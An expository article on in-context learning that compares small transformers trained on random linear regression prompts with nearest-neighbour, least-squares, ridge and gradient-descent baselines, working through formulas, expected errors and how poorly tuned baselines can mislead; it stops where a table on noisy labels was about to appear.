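# Comparing in-context learners with nearest-neighbour, ridge regression and gradient-descent baselines

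## In-context learning and the question the baselines answer

In-context learning is prediction from examples in a model's prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its current use when it presented GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could perform many tasks after a handful of demonstrations. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which the model completes with "dog".

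The prompt contains no instruction to translate, but the model may not have worked out the task from the two examples. Text from the web pairs *chien* with *dog* many times, so the examples may only have led the model to recall something it had already learned in training. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues leave open whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from its training.

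Researchers try to answer that question in a case simple enough to have an answer. They train a small model on prompts made of numbers, then compare its predictions with those of well-understood baselines, such as a nearest-neighbour rule, ridge regression and gradient descent.

### What a transformer does with a prompt

The models are transformers, the type of neural network behind current large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word fragment or, in a numerical prompt, one for each input and each output. It passes them through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector using information from the others.

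Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) defines it as a weighted sum. For each position the layer computes three vectors, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, glosses as a request, an address and some stored content. The layer scores how well one position's request matches every address, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and averages the contents with those weights. (The original names are query, key and value. From here on, "query" means only the last input in a prompt, the one whose output the model must predict.)

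Attention averages stored contents, weighted by similarity. This is close to a nearest-neighbour rule, so the architecture gives some reason to suspect that transformers look things up. But Zhao points out that one step of gradient descent on a linear regression problem, starting from zero weights, also predicts with a similarity-weighted sum of the prompt's labels. With more layers, the network can refine that first guess. Because the architecture allows both lookup and gradient descent, only experiments can show which one a transformer uses.

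### Why numbers, and why from scratch

Here is a numerical prompt with two examples and a query:

(1, 0) → 2, (0, 1) → 3, (2, 1) → ?

If the hidden function is linear, it doubles the first coordinate, triples the second and adds the results, so the answer is 7. Garg and colleagues used prompts of this kind with 20 coordinates per input. For each prompt they drew a random weight vector and random inputs, then computed the outputs. They trained a transformer of 9.5 million parameters only on these prompts, with 64 new prompts at each of 500,000 steps, or 32 million weight vectors in total. They then tested it on prompts built from new weight vectors.

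With random linear functions, the experimenter knows the right answer because the function that generated the examples also gives the output for the query. The experimenter can also use statistics to work out the best estimator and the error that no method can avoid, and has a complete record of the training data, down to each weight vector. With French nouns, nobody can write down the best possible guess from two examples or list everything relevant in the training text.

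The models in these experiments differ greatly from the systems people use. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from text, without being trained specifically to do regression. Garg and colleagues say that their results show what transformers can encode, and that it remains open how far large language models do anything similar.

### Two ways to look up an answer

"The model only looks things up" can mean two different things, and a test that rules out one may leave the other untouched.

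It can mean that the model copies labels from similar examples in the prompt. Transformers contain attention operations suited to this, called induction heads, which give high weight to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current item and carry it forward. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found that in language models these heads mostly help identify the set of possible labels and do much less to select the correct one. So the presence of induction heads doesn't establish how a model chooses its answer.

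Behaviour is more direct evidence, and in older language models it suggests that they copy labels from the prompt. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) included the review that a model had to classify among the examples in the prompt, sometimes with the wrong label. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, repeated the wrong label 73.9% of the time, and the larger GPT-NeoX did so 81.7% of the time. GPT-J classified about 84% of reviews from that dataset correctly when given ordinary examples, so if it had ignored the planted label, it would have given the wrong answer perhaps one time in six.

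Results for current models are more mixed. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models on prompts in which copying and rule-following lead to different answers. On an ordinary test both lead to the same answer, so the test can't distinguish them. Each prompt defines endings for made-up words, such as *-il* for small, *-or* for big, *-um* for one and *-nak* for many. It shows three of the four combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and the model must then complete "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*, while copying the ending of the closest example gives *wug-or-um*. Of the total probability given to these two answers, six models put at least 70% on the copied one, eight put at most 30% on it, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the split, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the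 definitions.

The other meaning is that the model retrieves a task it learned during training. On this view, the examples show the model which known task to apply. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) gave strong evidence for this. It found that language models kept up to 95% of the benefit of demonstrations when the prompt supplied only the inputs or only the set of labels, in the right format, without correctly pairing the two. The models must have learned the pairing largely in training. For example, a model that already links a glowing review with the word "positive" doesn't need a demonstration to learn that link.

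For regression, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, defined an exact rival predictor that retrieves stored tasks. They trained transformers on a finite list of weight vectors. The retrieving predictor averages the vectors on that list, giving more weight to those that better account for the examples in the prompt. No predictor does better on tasks from the list, so ordinary training pushes a model towards retrieval. On a new task, ridge regression does better because the retrieving predictor can only mix old vectors. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call the retrieving predictor memorising and ridge regression generalising, and found that transformers move between the two as the number of training tasks and the length of training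 change.

Copying fails when the closest example has a misleading label, even if the task is familiar, whereas retrieval fails when the task is new, however helpful the closest example is. A model that had retrieved the right weight vector would pass every test against a neighbour rule, because a stored linear function predicts well even far from any example.

### What the rival predictors do

A neighbour rule averages the labels of the examples whose inputs are closest to the query, without fitting a function. Least squares chooses the weight vector with the smallest total squared error on the examples. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, infinitely many weight vectors fit perfectly, and least squares chooses the shortest. If the only example has input (1, 0) and label 2, the first weight must be 2 but the second could be anything. Least squares sets the second weight to zero,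 so it predicts 4 for the query (2, 1).

Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights, which pulls the fitted weights towards zero. This reduces accuracy when the outputs are exact but improves it when they are noisy, because the weights then fit less of the noise. Gradient descent starts from initial weights, usually zero, and moves them in small steps in the direction that most reduces the error. If it is stopped early, the weights are only part of the way to the least-squares fit.

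These procedures agree on some prompts. The table gives their predictions when the true function is, as above, twice the first coordinate plus three times the second. The neighbour rule uses one neighbour, the ridge penalty has strength 1, and gradient descent starts from zero weights and takes one step of size 0.5 on half the summed squared error.

| Predictor | Examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 3; query (2, 1) | Same examples; query (1, 0) | Examples (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 2) → 6; query (2, 1) |
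|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour rule | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Least squares | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Ridge regression | 3.5 | 1 | 4.4 |
| One gradient step | 3.5 | 1 | 8 |

If a model answers 2 in the middle column, it may be copying a label or fitting a line, because the query repeats an example and both methods return that example's label. An answer of 3.5 in the first column rules out the neighbour rule and least squares, but not ridge regression or a single gradient step. Those two methods produce the same weights from these two examples, so further queries can't separate them, but doubling the length of one example's input does. Agreement with an estimator is evidence only against other estimators that would give different answers on the same prompts, which is why choosing the prompts is such a large part of the work.

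### Accuracy, same predictions, same steps

Reports that a transformer "does linear regression in context" can contain any of three claims, and each calls for its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model is accurate. To support it, we only need to measure the model's error against the true outputs on fresh prompts. Garg and colleagues report an error of 0.0006 after 40 examples in 20 dimensions, where always answering zero gives an error of 1. That is too low for the model to be using a method that does much worse on the same prompts, such as nearest neighbours, but the model could be using any method that does about as well.

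A stronger claim is that the model gives the same predictions as a particular estimator. Equal error is not enough to show this. If the true output is 7, predictions of 6 and 8 have the same squared error but differ by 2. Showing it requires comparing the two sets of outputs directly on each prompt, including prompts where the estimator is wrong. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) calls the average squared gap between them the squared prediction difference. Its transformer stayed within 0.01 of least squares for almost any number of examples, and the match held when there were fewer examples than coordinates. This case is informative because many weight vectors fit the prompt, and the model's outputs followed the one that least squares selects.

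Such a match shows agreement only on the kind of prompt tested. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers trained for in-context least squares failed when the distribution of prompts shifted. A program that actually ran least squares would apply the same procedure whatever distribution its inputs came from.

The strongest claim is that the model computes its predictions by the same steps as the estimator. Outputs alone cannot establish this, because different procedures can give the same result. For example, gradient descent from zero weights, run long enough, reaches the same vector that least squares computes by formula. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer can carry out the steps of gradient descent and ridge regression by constructing suitable weights, but this is weak evidence for the claim, because training may find quite different weights.

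So the evidence has to come from inside the network. Probing, the less invasive method, trains a small auxiliary model to predict a quantity, such as the least-squares weight vector, from the transformer's internal vectors. Akyürek and colleagues could recover that vector from the later layers, though it was encoded less directly than in their own constructions. They call this evidence preliminary, and a later result on a different task justifies their caution.

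Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to report a chosen digit of a number written in a chosen base. The textbook method raises the base to a power, divides the number by the result, rounds down and takes a remainder. The models were 99.83% accurate on new combinations of number and base, and probes recovered the intermediate quantities almost perfectly. However, probes also did fairly well on untrained networks, which is a reason for caution about probe results. At the position where probes had read the quotient best, the researchers replaced the information passed on to the answer with information from another prompt. When the other prompt differed only in the number, or only in the base, the answer never changed. When it differed only in which digit to report, the answer switched to the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The quotient depends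 on all three, so the models cannot have used it along that route to produce the answer, even though probes could read it there.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for OLMo-2-1B, a pretrained language model. On sequences with hidden states that the model had to track, the probes succeeded but the intervention failed.

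## Setting up the regression task and computing the baselines

Most later experiments on in-context regression copy the procedure of Garg and colleagues, sometimes with small changes of scale. The procedure uses only Gaussian random numbers and linear functions, so we can calculate the expected error of most baselines before training anything.

### Drawing the prompts

To build one prompt, the experimenter draws a weight vector w of d = 20 numbers, each independently from a standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The inputs x₁, x₂, … come from the same distribution. Each label is y = w·x, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, with no added noise. The prompt lists x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, followed by the query.

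A standard Gaussian over weight vectors favours no direction, so before the model has seen any examples, its best prediction is zero for every query. The Gaussian also gives the Bayes-optimal predictor a simple formula.

Each label is a sum of 20 products that each have variance 1, so always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of 20. Dividing squared errors by d, which is 20 here, gives the normalised error. *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning* (Abedsoltan, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) instead draws weights with variance 1/d, which gives the labels variance 1 before any noise. This changes the correct ridge penalty but not the normalised errors.

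### Training on every prefix

A transformer needs vectors of one size, so Garg and colleagues pad each label with 19 zeros to make it as long as an input. A learned linear map then turns every input and padded label into a vector of 256 numbers. They read the model's prediction for each label at the position of the matching input, where the network has access only to the earlier pairs and the current input, so the label can't leak into the prediction.

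A prompt with 41 pairs therefore gives 41 predictions in one pass, the first based on no examples and the last on 40. The training loss is the average squared error over all of them. This uses each prompt efficiently and trains a single model for every prompt length, so its error curve can be compared fairly with a baseline's. A model trained at only some lengths may fail at others. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained one on a harder task, at lengths spaced ten apart, and it did poorly at the lengths in between.

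Squared error is a natural loss here because the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probability given the prompt. Training on it pushes the model towards the Bayes-optimal predictor, which outputs this average and which we can compute for this task.

### The model and its training schedule

The 9.5-million-parameter model has the GPT-2 architecture, with 12 layers and 8 attention heads per layer. Garg and colleagues also trained versions with 1.2 million and 0.2 million parameters. The larger models were more accurate, and the gain was often greatest on prompts unlike the training data, so the largest model is a good choice for the main experiments.

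Each of the 500,000 training steps uses 64 new prompts, so the model can't overfit to particular ones, and Garg and colleagues switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. A run in 20 dimensions took 7 hours on one consumer graphics card. The optimiser, Adam, adjusts the transformer's parameters using a variant of gradient descent. The gradient-descent baseline is a separate procedure that fits a weight vector to the examples in one prompt.

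Training uses curriculum learning, which means it starts with an easier version of the task. At first, only 5 coordinates of each input are non-zero and each prompt has 11 pairs. The schedule adds one coordinate and two pairs every 2,000 steps, reaching the full 20 coordinates and 41 pairs at step 30,000. The remaining 94% of training uses the full task.

The curriculum is used to speed up training. Without it, the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops sharply. In 20 or more dimensions, the curriculum often brought the error down four times faster, and in 50 dimensions no run without it made any progress in 500,000 steps. In 20 dimensions the final accuracy was about the same with or without it, although the model trained without it did slightly better on inputs that varied much more in some directions than in others. With the curriculum, the training loss should rise at first, because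 each added coordinate increases the variance of the labels.

### Formulas for the baselines

In the formulas below, X is the matrix whose k rows are the inputs in the prompt, and y is the list of their labels. Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix. Every method except the neighbour rule estimates the weight vector as ŵ and predicts ŵ·x for a query x.

| Baseline | Formula |
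|---|---|
| Neighbour rule | average label of the m examples closest to x |
| Averaging | ŵ = (1/k) Xᵀy, the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ |
| Gradient descent | start from w = 0 and repeat w ← w + (η/k) Xᵀ(y − Xw) |
| Least squares | ŵ = X⁺y |
| Ridge regression | ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy |

Here η is the step size and λ is the ridge penalty. X⁺ is the pseudoinverse, and multiplying it by the labels gives the shortest of the best-fitting weight vectors. If the examples cover all d directions, X⁺ equals (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, and least squares is ridge regression with λ = 0. If there are fewer than m examples, the neighbour rule averages all their labels, and if there are none, it predicts zero.

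Averaging works because, for standard Gaussian inputs, the vector yx equals w on average. Garg and colleagues included it because it needs no matrix inversion, so it might be easier for a network to learn than least squares.

The neighbour rule also has softer versions. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* uses three neighbours, weighted both equally and by distance. Abedsoltan and colleagues describe kernel smoothers, which average all the labels and give more weight to nearby examples. One of them, the Hilbert estimate, weights each label by 1 divided by the distance to the power d and has no settings to tune. In 20 dimensions it behaves much like a rule with very few neighbours, because an example 10% further away than another gets less than a sixth of its weight.

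### How the estimators are related

Averaging is one step of gradient descent from w = 0. The update in the table then reduces to (η/k) Xᵀy, which is the averaging formula when the step size η is 1. Any other step size multiplies the averaging prediction by η.

Gradient descent from zero, run long enough with a small enough step size, reaches the least-squares answer, and when many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly, it reaches the shortest one. Each update adds a weighted sum of the inputs in the prompt, so the weights always remain a combination of those inputs. Any other perfect fit differs from the one gradient descent reaches by a vector at right angles to all the inputs, which changes no prediction on the examples and makes the weights longer. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives this proof. If the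 step is too large, each update overshoots by more than the last and the weights grow without limit.

The proof depends on the weights starting at zero. If they start at random values, their component orthogonal to the inputs never changes, so with fewer examples than coordinates the result is not the least-squares answer. The number of steps also matters, because gradient descent converges fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If it stops early, the weights have barely moved along the other directions, and Hastie and colleagues note that this makes early-stopped gradient descent closely related to ridge regression.

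Ridge regression with the right penalty is the Bayes-optimal predictor for Gaussian tasks. Suppose that each weight has prior variance τ² and each label carries Gaussian noise with variance σ². Given the prompt, the logarithm of the probability of a weight vector w is, up to a constant,

−‖y − Xw‖² / (2σ²) − ‖w‖² / (2τ²).

Multiplying the log posterior by −2σ² gives ‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖², up to a constant. Ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ² minimises this expression, so it finds the most probable weight vector given the prompt. The posterior is Gaussian, so its peak is also its mean, which gives the lowest expected squared error. As the noise goes to zero, so does the penalty, and ridge regression becomes minimum-norm least squares, the best predictor for noiseless prompts.

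The value of λ depends on the scale of the weights and on the convention for writing the penalty. It equals the noise variance σ² if the weights have variance 1. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) derives a value of dσ² for weights with variance 1/d. In one experiment of Abedsoltan and colleagues, with 20 dimensions and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the correct penalty is therefore 5. Hastie and colleagues multiply the penalty by the number of examples, so with 40 examples they would write the same penalty as 0.125.

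### A worked example

Suppose the two examples are (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3, and the query is (−1, 2). Then XᵀX has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and Xᵀy is (5, 3).

For least squares, the first example requires the first weight to be 2, and the second requires the weights to add up to 3, so the weights are 2 and 1. Ridge regression with λ = 1 adds 1 to each diagonal entry of XᵀX, so the equations become 3a + b = 5 and a + 2b = 3, and the solution is a = 1.4 and b = 0.8. One gradient step of size 1 gives weights equal to half of Xᵀy, because there are two examples. The squared distances from the query to the two examples are 8 and 5, so the neighbour rule copies the label of the second.

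| Predictor | Weights | Prediction for (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (2, 1) | 0 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (1.4, 0.8) | 0.2 |
| One gradient step, η = 1 | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| One neighbour | none | 3 |

The gradient-descent prediction falls to 0.25 after two steps and about 0.05 after ten, approaching the least-squares value of 0.

If the labels are exact, the hidden weights are (2, 1) and the right answer is 0. A nearest-neighbour rule can't predict 0 with any number of neighbours, because an average of 2 and 3 is never below 2. If the weights and the noise both have variance 1, the best prediction is the ridge value of 0.2. The best answer for the same two examples therefore depends on how the experimenter generated the labels. These numbers are also useful for quickly testing new code, since a mistake in the step size or the penalty would change its output.

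### Errors to expect without noise

Without noise, least squares recovers the part of w that lies in the span of the inputs and sets the rest to zero. With k ≤ d Gaussian inputs, this span is a random k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space. All directions are equally likely, so the subspace contains on average a fraction k/d of the squared length of w. The expected normalised error is therefore 1 − k/d up to k = d, and zero for larger k. Hastie and colleagues derive this result with the same symmetry argument.

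The error of averaging also follows from symmetry. We can rotate the coordinates so that w points along the first axis, and scale w to length 1. Each label is then the first coordinate of its input. The estimate of the first weight is the average of k squared Gaussians, which is correct on average and has variance 2/k. The other d − 1 weights are zero, and the estimate of each is an average of k products of independent Gaussians, which has variance 1/k. The total error is 2/k + (d − 1)/k = (d + 1)/k.

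A different step size η multiplies the estimate by η. The error becomes (1 − η)² + η²(d + 1)/k, where the first term comes from shrinking the weights and the second from their random scatter. The best step size is k/(k + d + 1), which gives an error of (d + 1)/(k + d + 1). *Finite Sample Analysis and Bounds of Generalization Error of Gradient Descent* (Duraisamy, 2024) derives these results and the terms for noisy labels, and its simulations in 40 dimensions agree with the formulas.

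For d = 20, the expected normalised errors are:

| Examples (k) | Least squares | Averaging (step size 1) | One tuned gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 4.20 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.10 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.51 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Averaging is worse than always predicting zero until the prompt has more than 21 examples. One gradient-descent step with a tuned step size is better than always predicting zero even when the prompt has only one example, and it nearly matches least squares on very short prompts.

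The neighbour rule improves much more slowly. With k examples, a ball around the query that contains just one of them has a volume proportional to 1/k, so its radius is proportional to k^(−1/d). A linear function changes in proportion to distance, so the squared error of the one-neighbour rule shrinks roughly as k^(−2/d). For d = 20 this is k^(−0.1), so halving the error takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as many examples.

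That rate applies to long prompts. With a single example, the one-neighbour rule has an error of exactly 2, because the average squared distance between two independent Gaussian points is 2d. With 40 examples the error falls to about 1, which is no better than always predicting zero.

Neighbour rules do worse when the labels are noisy. *On k-nearest-neighbor regression in metric spaces* (October 2026) proves that without noise, even one neighbour is enough for the error to approach zero as the number of examples grows. But if the labels are random signs, +1 or −1, averaging m of them leaves an error of 1/m however many examples there are. The number of neighbours therefore has to grow with the prompt, which makes the error fall more slowly. For functions that change at most in proportion to distance, the standard rate in *Benefit of Interpolation in Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2022) implies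 that halving the error in 20 dimensions then takes about 2,000 times as many examples.

### How a badly tuned baseline flatters the model

A transformer that only took one gradient step of the best size would have an error of 0.68 with ten examples, while the averaging baseline has an error of 2.1. On a chart, the transformer would seem to have learned a much better method than gradient descent, although the two differ only in step size. Garg and colleagues used averaging with a step size of 1. Their main result doesn't depend on that choice, because the trained model's error at 40 examples is hundreds of times smaller than even a tuned step would give. For a small model or a short prompt, the choice of step size could determine the conclusion.

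The best step size also changes with the data. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) derives it for uniformly distributed inputs. Large values are rarer under a uniform distribution than under a Gaussian, so the estimates vary slightly less and the best step size is slightly larger. For noisy labels, Duraisamy's formula adds a term to the denominator. For typical weights, this term equals the ridge penalty λ = σ²/τ², so the best step size is about k/(k + d + 1 + λ).

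With enough noise, a single tuned gradient-descent step can be a strong competitor. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023) studies a simplified attention model whose prediction takes the form of such a step. It proves that the model's error bound matches that of tuned ridge regression when training and test prompts have similar lengths. Without noise, this match is impossible once the number of examples k reaches the dimension d, because least squares is then exact and a single step is not.

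Leaving out the ridge penalty can be just as misleading. Suppose d = 20 and the weights and noise each have variance 1, so that noise makes up only 5% of the variance of the labels. With 18 examples, Duraisamy's formula gives least squares an expected error of 1.0 against the noise-free output, no better than predicting zero. Ridge regression with λ = 1 has an error of about 0.25, by a standard approximation for high dimensions. A transformer that reached 0.25 would have a quarter of the error of least squares, but it would only have matched ridge regression, which is the correct baseline here. With 40 examples the choice hardly matters, because least squares has an error of 0.053 and ridge regression about 0.046.

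More generally, Hastie and colleagues show that when the inputs vary equally in all directions, tuned ridge regression beats unpenalised least squares at every level of noise and every ratio of examples to dimensions. If the experimenter draws the weights from a known Gaussian, the best penalty is σ²/τ² at every prompt length, so it needs no tuning. For a single fixed weight vector, the best penalty can change with the number of examples, as *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) found in a 30-dimensional problem whose inputs varied more in some directions than in others.

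The number of neighbours, k, matters fairly little provided it is more than one. Tsipras and Garg (2022), in *in context learning*, the code released with the original experiments, set it to three for linear regression, beside the comment "should we be picking k optimally". By a rough calculation, going from one neighbour to three lowers the error at 40 examples from about 1 to about 0.7, and going from three to five changes little. Three was therefore a reasonable choice for that experiment, though it may not be for other functions or dimensions. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) is more thorough and compares language models with 70 versions of the neighbour rule.

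When the experimenter doesn't know the best setting, cross-validation can choose it. It hides some of the examples, fits the rest with each candidate setting and keeps the setting that best predicts the hidden labels. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) used it to choose among ten neighbourhood widths and six ridge penalties for a baseline that fits a cubic polynomial around each query. The transformer still did better, but a cubic in three dimensions has 20 coefficients, more than the 15 examples in the shortest prompts. The transformer had also learned in training what kinds of function were likely, while the baseline had only the prompt. This prior information may explain part of the transformer's advantage, and a baseline that also had it would be a harder test.

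A baseline setting that works best at one prompt length can work poorly at another. For sparse linear functions, Garg and colleagues chose the Lasso penalty that did best with 10 examples, and for decision trees they chose the settings that did best with 100. At other lengths, the baseline's error may be higher than it would be with settings tuned for that length.

In the released code, the default gradient-descent baseline for the neural-network task takes 100 steps, while the paper reports 5,000, so running it unchanged may compare the model with a weaker baseline than the published one. According to a comment in the code, least squares should run on the CPU, because the GPU solver can return wrong answers when the inputs don't span enough directions. The code also draws new prompts for each predictor. This works for average errors, but the squared prediction difference requires both predictors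 to answer the same prompts, so the experimenter has to save one set and use it for both.

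## Comparing errors and predictions as prompt length and noise vary

The simplest way to compare a trained transformer with the baselines is to plot each one's normalised error against the number of examples in the prompt. Garg and colleagues did this for 1,280 new prompts with 20-dimensional inputs and noiseless labels. Their transformer's error stays close to that of least squares at every length up to 40 examples. With 20 examples, least squares has an error of 0 and the transformer has an error of 0.02. With 40 examples, the transformer's error is 0.0006, while averaging has an error of about 0.5 and the nearest-neighbour rule has a higher one.

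### Reading the error curve

The least-squares error falls linearly by 0.05 per example up to 20 examples, and no predictor can do better on average. If a model's curve is clearly below this line, the code probably has a mistake, such as a label that leaks into the prediction. A curve above the line means the model doesn't use all the information in the examples.

A prompt with 20 examples contains just enough information to recover the weights, but recovering them accurately is hard. Twenty random inputs in 20 dimensions usually lie close to a smaller subspace. To find the component of the weight vector outside that subspace, a method has to divide by a number close to zero, which magnifies any small error in the labels or the arithmetic.

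This may be why the transformer does so much worse at 20 examples than at 40. Suppose its limited accuracy has the same effect as a little noise in the labels. Noise with a variance of 0.011, about 0.06% of the variance of the labels, would give a correctly tuned ridge regression an error of 0.0006 at 40 examples and very roughly 0.025 at 20. The transformer's measured error at 20 is 0.02. Two points can't confirm the idea, but they suggest the model could be using the same slightly inaccurate method at both lengths.

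Beyond 20 examples, least squares is exact, so all the remaining error comes from the model. Long prompts help rule out weak methods such as averaging and neighbour rules, which still have large errors there. They are much less useful for telling good methods apart, because least squares, ridge regression with a small penalty and gradient descent run for many steps give nearly the same answers.

### When equal errors mean equal predictions

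Two predictors with the same error can make very different predictions. With 18 examples in 20 dimensions, and weights and label noise each of variance 1, least squares has the same expected error as always predicting zero. But the mean squared gap between their predictions, on the same normalised scale, is 1.8, compared with 2 between the correct answers to two unrelated tasks.

There is an important exception. Let M be the model's prediction, B the Bayes-optimal prediction and y the true output. Then

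E[(M − y)²] = E[(M − B)²] + E[(B − y)²] + 2E[(M − B)(B − y)].

B is the average of y given the prompt, so B − y averages to zero for each prompt. The prompt also fixes M − B, so the last term is zero. The model's error therefore exceeds the optimal error by exactly the mean squared difference between M and B.

For Gaussian tasks without noise, least squares is the Bayes-optimal predictor. If a model's mean squared error is within 0.01 of the least-squares error, its predictions must therefore be within 0.01 of the least-squares predictions, in mean square. So Garg's error curve shows agreement with least squares, though only on prompts like those in training. The argument fails for any baseline that isn't optimal, so a model with the same error as a nearest-neighbour rule may make very different predictions.

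Even when the argument applies, measuring the gap directly is better. With 10 examples, the error of least squares varies so much from prompt to prompt that an average over 1,280 prompts has a standard error of about 0.02. A difference of 0.01 between two predictors' curves could therefore easily be chance if we test them on different prompts. Using the same prompts for both lets us subtract one prediction from the other, which cancels the error they share.

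### Two measures of agreement

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* uses two measures. The first is the squared prediction difference, which in symbols is

E[(A(D, x) − B(D, x))²],

for two predictors A and B, averaged over random sets of examples D and queries x.

The second measure, the implicit linear weight difference, compares the linear functions that two predictors appear to use. The experimenter fixes one set of examples, collects each predictor's outputs on many new queries, and fits a weight vector to each predictor's outputs by least squares. The measure is the average squared distance between the two weight vectors.

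If both predictors are linear in the query and the queries are standard Gaussian, the two measures are equal. If either predictor is nonlinear, the second measure misses part of the disagreement. For example, a weight vector fitted to the outputs of a neighbour rule describes them badly. We therefore need to check that the linear fit is good before interpreting the second measure.

Akyürek and colleagues trained their transformer on exact labels, with inputs in 8 dimensions and up to 40 examples. They compared it with these predictors:

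- least squares, and ridge regression with penalties of 0.1 and 0.5;
- one step of gradient descent on all the examples, with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.02;
- one pass of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example in turn, with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.03;
- the average of the three nearest neighbours, with and without weighting by distance.

Least squares gave the best match on both measures.

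In 8 dimensions with 40 examples, even the best-tuned single step of gradient descent has a normalised error of 9/49, or about 0.18. Least squares is exact at that length, so the gap between its predictions and those of the single step is also 0.18. The gap between the transformer and least squares is less than 0.01, which rules out a single step.

One pass of stochastic gradient descent comes closer to matching least squares. With the update rule from Akyürek and colleagues and the larger of their two learning rates, each example multiplies the expected error by about 0.92. After 40 examples the error is 0.03, which would be hard to distinguish from zero on most charts. After 12 examples it is still 0.35, while least squares is already exact. A comparison that used only 40-example prompts might not have separated the two methods convincingly.

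### Agreement when the examples leave the answer open

The match between the model and least squares is most informative when there are fewer examples than coordinates, because least squares is then only one of many perfect fits. With 4 examples in 8 dimensions, gradient descent from random initial weights of variance 1 reaches a different perfect fit, and its predictions differ from those of least squares by 0.5 on the normalised scale. The model can therefore agree with least squares only if it fills in the missing information in the same way.

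The predictions of Akyürek and colleagues' transformer converged to those of the least-squares solution with the smallest norm. Other experiments with trained transformers found the same, including those in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023).

Garg and colleagues looked at the same question by keeping the examples fixed and moving the query. With 10 examples in 20 dimensions, the ideal prediction uses only the part of the true weight vector that lies in the span of the inputs. As the query moved along a random line, the transformer's output closely followed this ideal, provided the query was about as long as a typical training input. They also computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query, which measures how the output responds to small changes in each coordinate. For a linear predictor, this gradient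 is the weight vector. The transformer's gradient pointed almost exactly in the ideal direction for every number of examples. This test compares only directions, so a model that halved all its predictions would also pass it, although the halving would show up in the error curve.

It would be natural to conclude that transformers prefer short weight vectors, but the preference may come entirely from the training data. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) derives the Bayes-optimal estimator for tasks drawn from a Gaussian with any mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀:

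ŵ = (XᵀX/σ² + Σ₀⁻¹)⁻¹ (Xᵀy/σ² + Σ₀⁻¹μ₀).

With a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction, this estimator is ordinary ridge regression. With a nonzero mean μ₀, it pulls the weights towards μ₀. If the variances are equal, then as the noise goes to zero the estimator approaches the perfect fit whose weights are closest to μ₀, which is usually not the one with the smallest norm.

Given the single example (1, 0) → 2, least squares predicts 4 for the query (2, 1). But if the training tasks were centred on (0, 5), the best guess for the second weight would be 5, and the best prediction would be 9. The tasks in the experiments so far were centred on zero, so a model that had learned the distribution of tasks would make the same predictions as one that had learned the least-squares rule. Agreement with least squares on short prompts therefore can't show which of the two a model has learned,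 but it does show that the model makes the best predictions for the tasks it was trained on when the examples don't determine all the weights.

### Adding noise to the labels

Noise separates least squares from ridge regression, and it does so most clearly when the number of examples is close to the dimension. To see why, write the labels as y = Xw + ε, where ε is the noise. With at least as many examples as dimensions, least squares gives

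ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = w + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

The second term is the error in the weights. For given inputs, its expected squared length is σ² times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (XᵀX)⁻¹. For standard Gaussian inputs, (XᵀX)⁻¹ averages I/(k − d − 1), so its trace averages d/(k − d − 1). Dividing by d gives a normalised error of σ²/(k − d − 1). With 40 examples, 20 dimensions and noise of variance 1, this is 1/19, or about 0.053.

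With fewer examples than dimensions, the directions that the examples don't cover contribute 1 − k/d to the error, as before, and the noise contributes σ²k/(d(d − k − 1)). The table gives the total error for 20 dimensions and a noise variance of 1. The ridge regression figures use a standard approximation for high dimensions.

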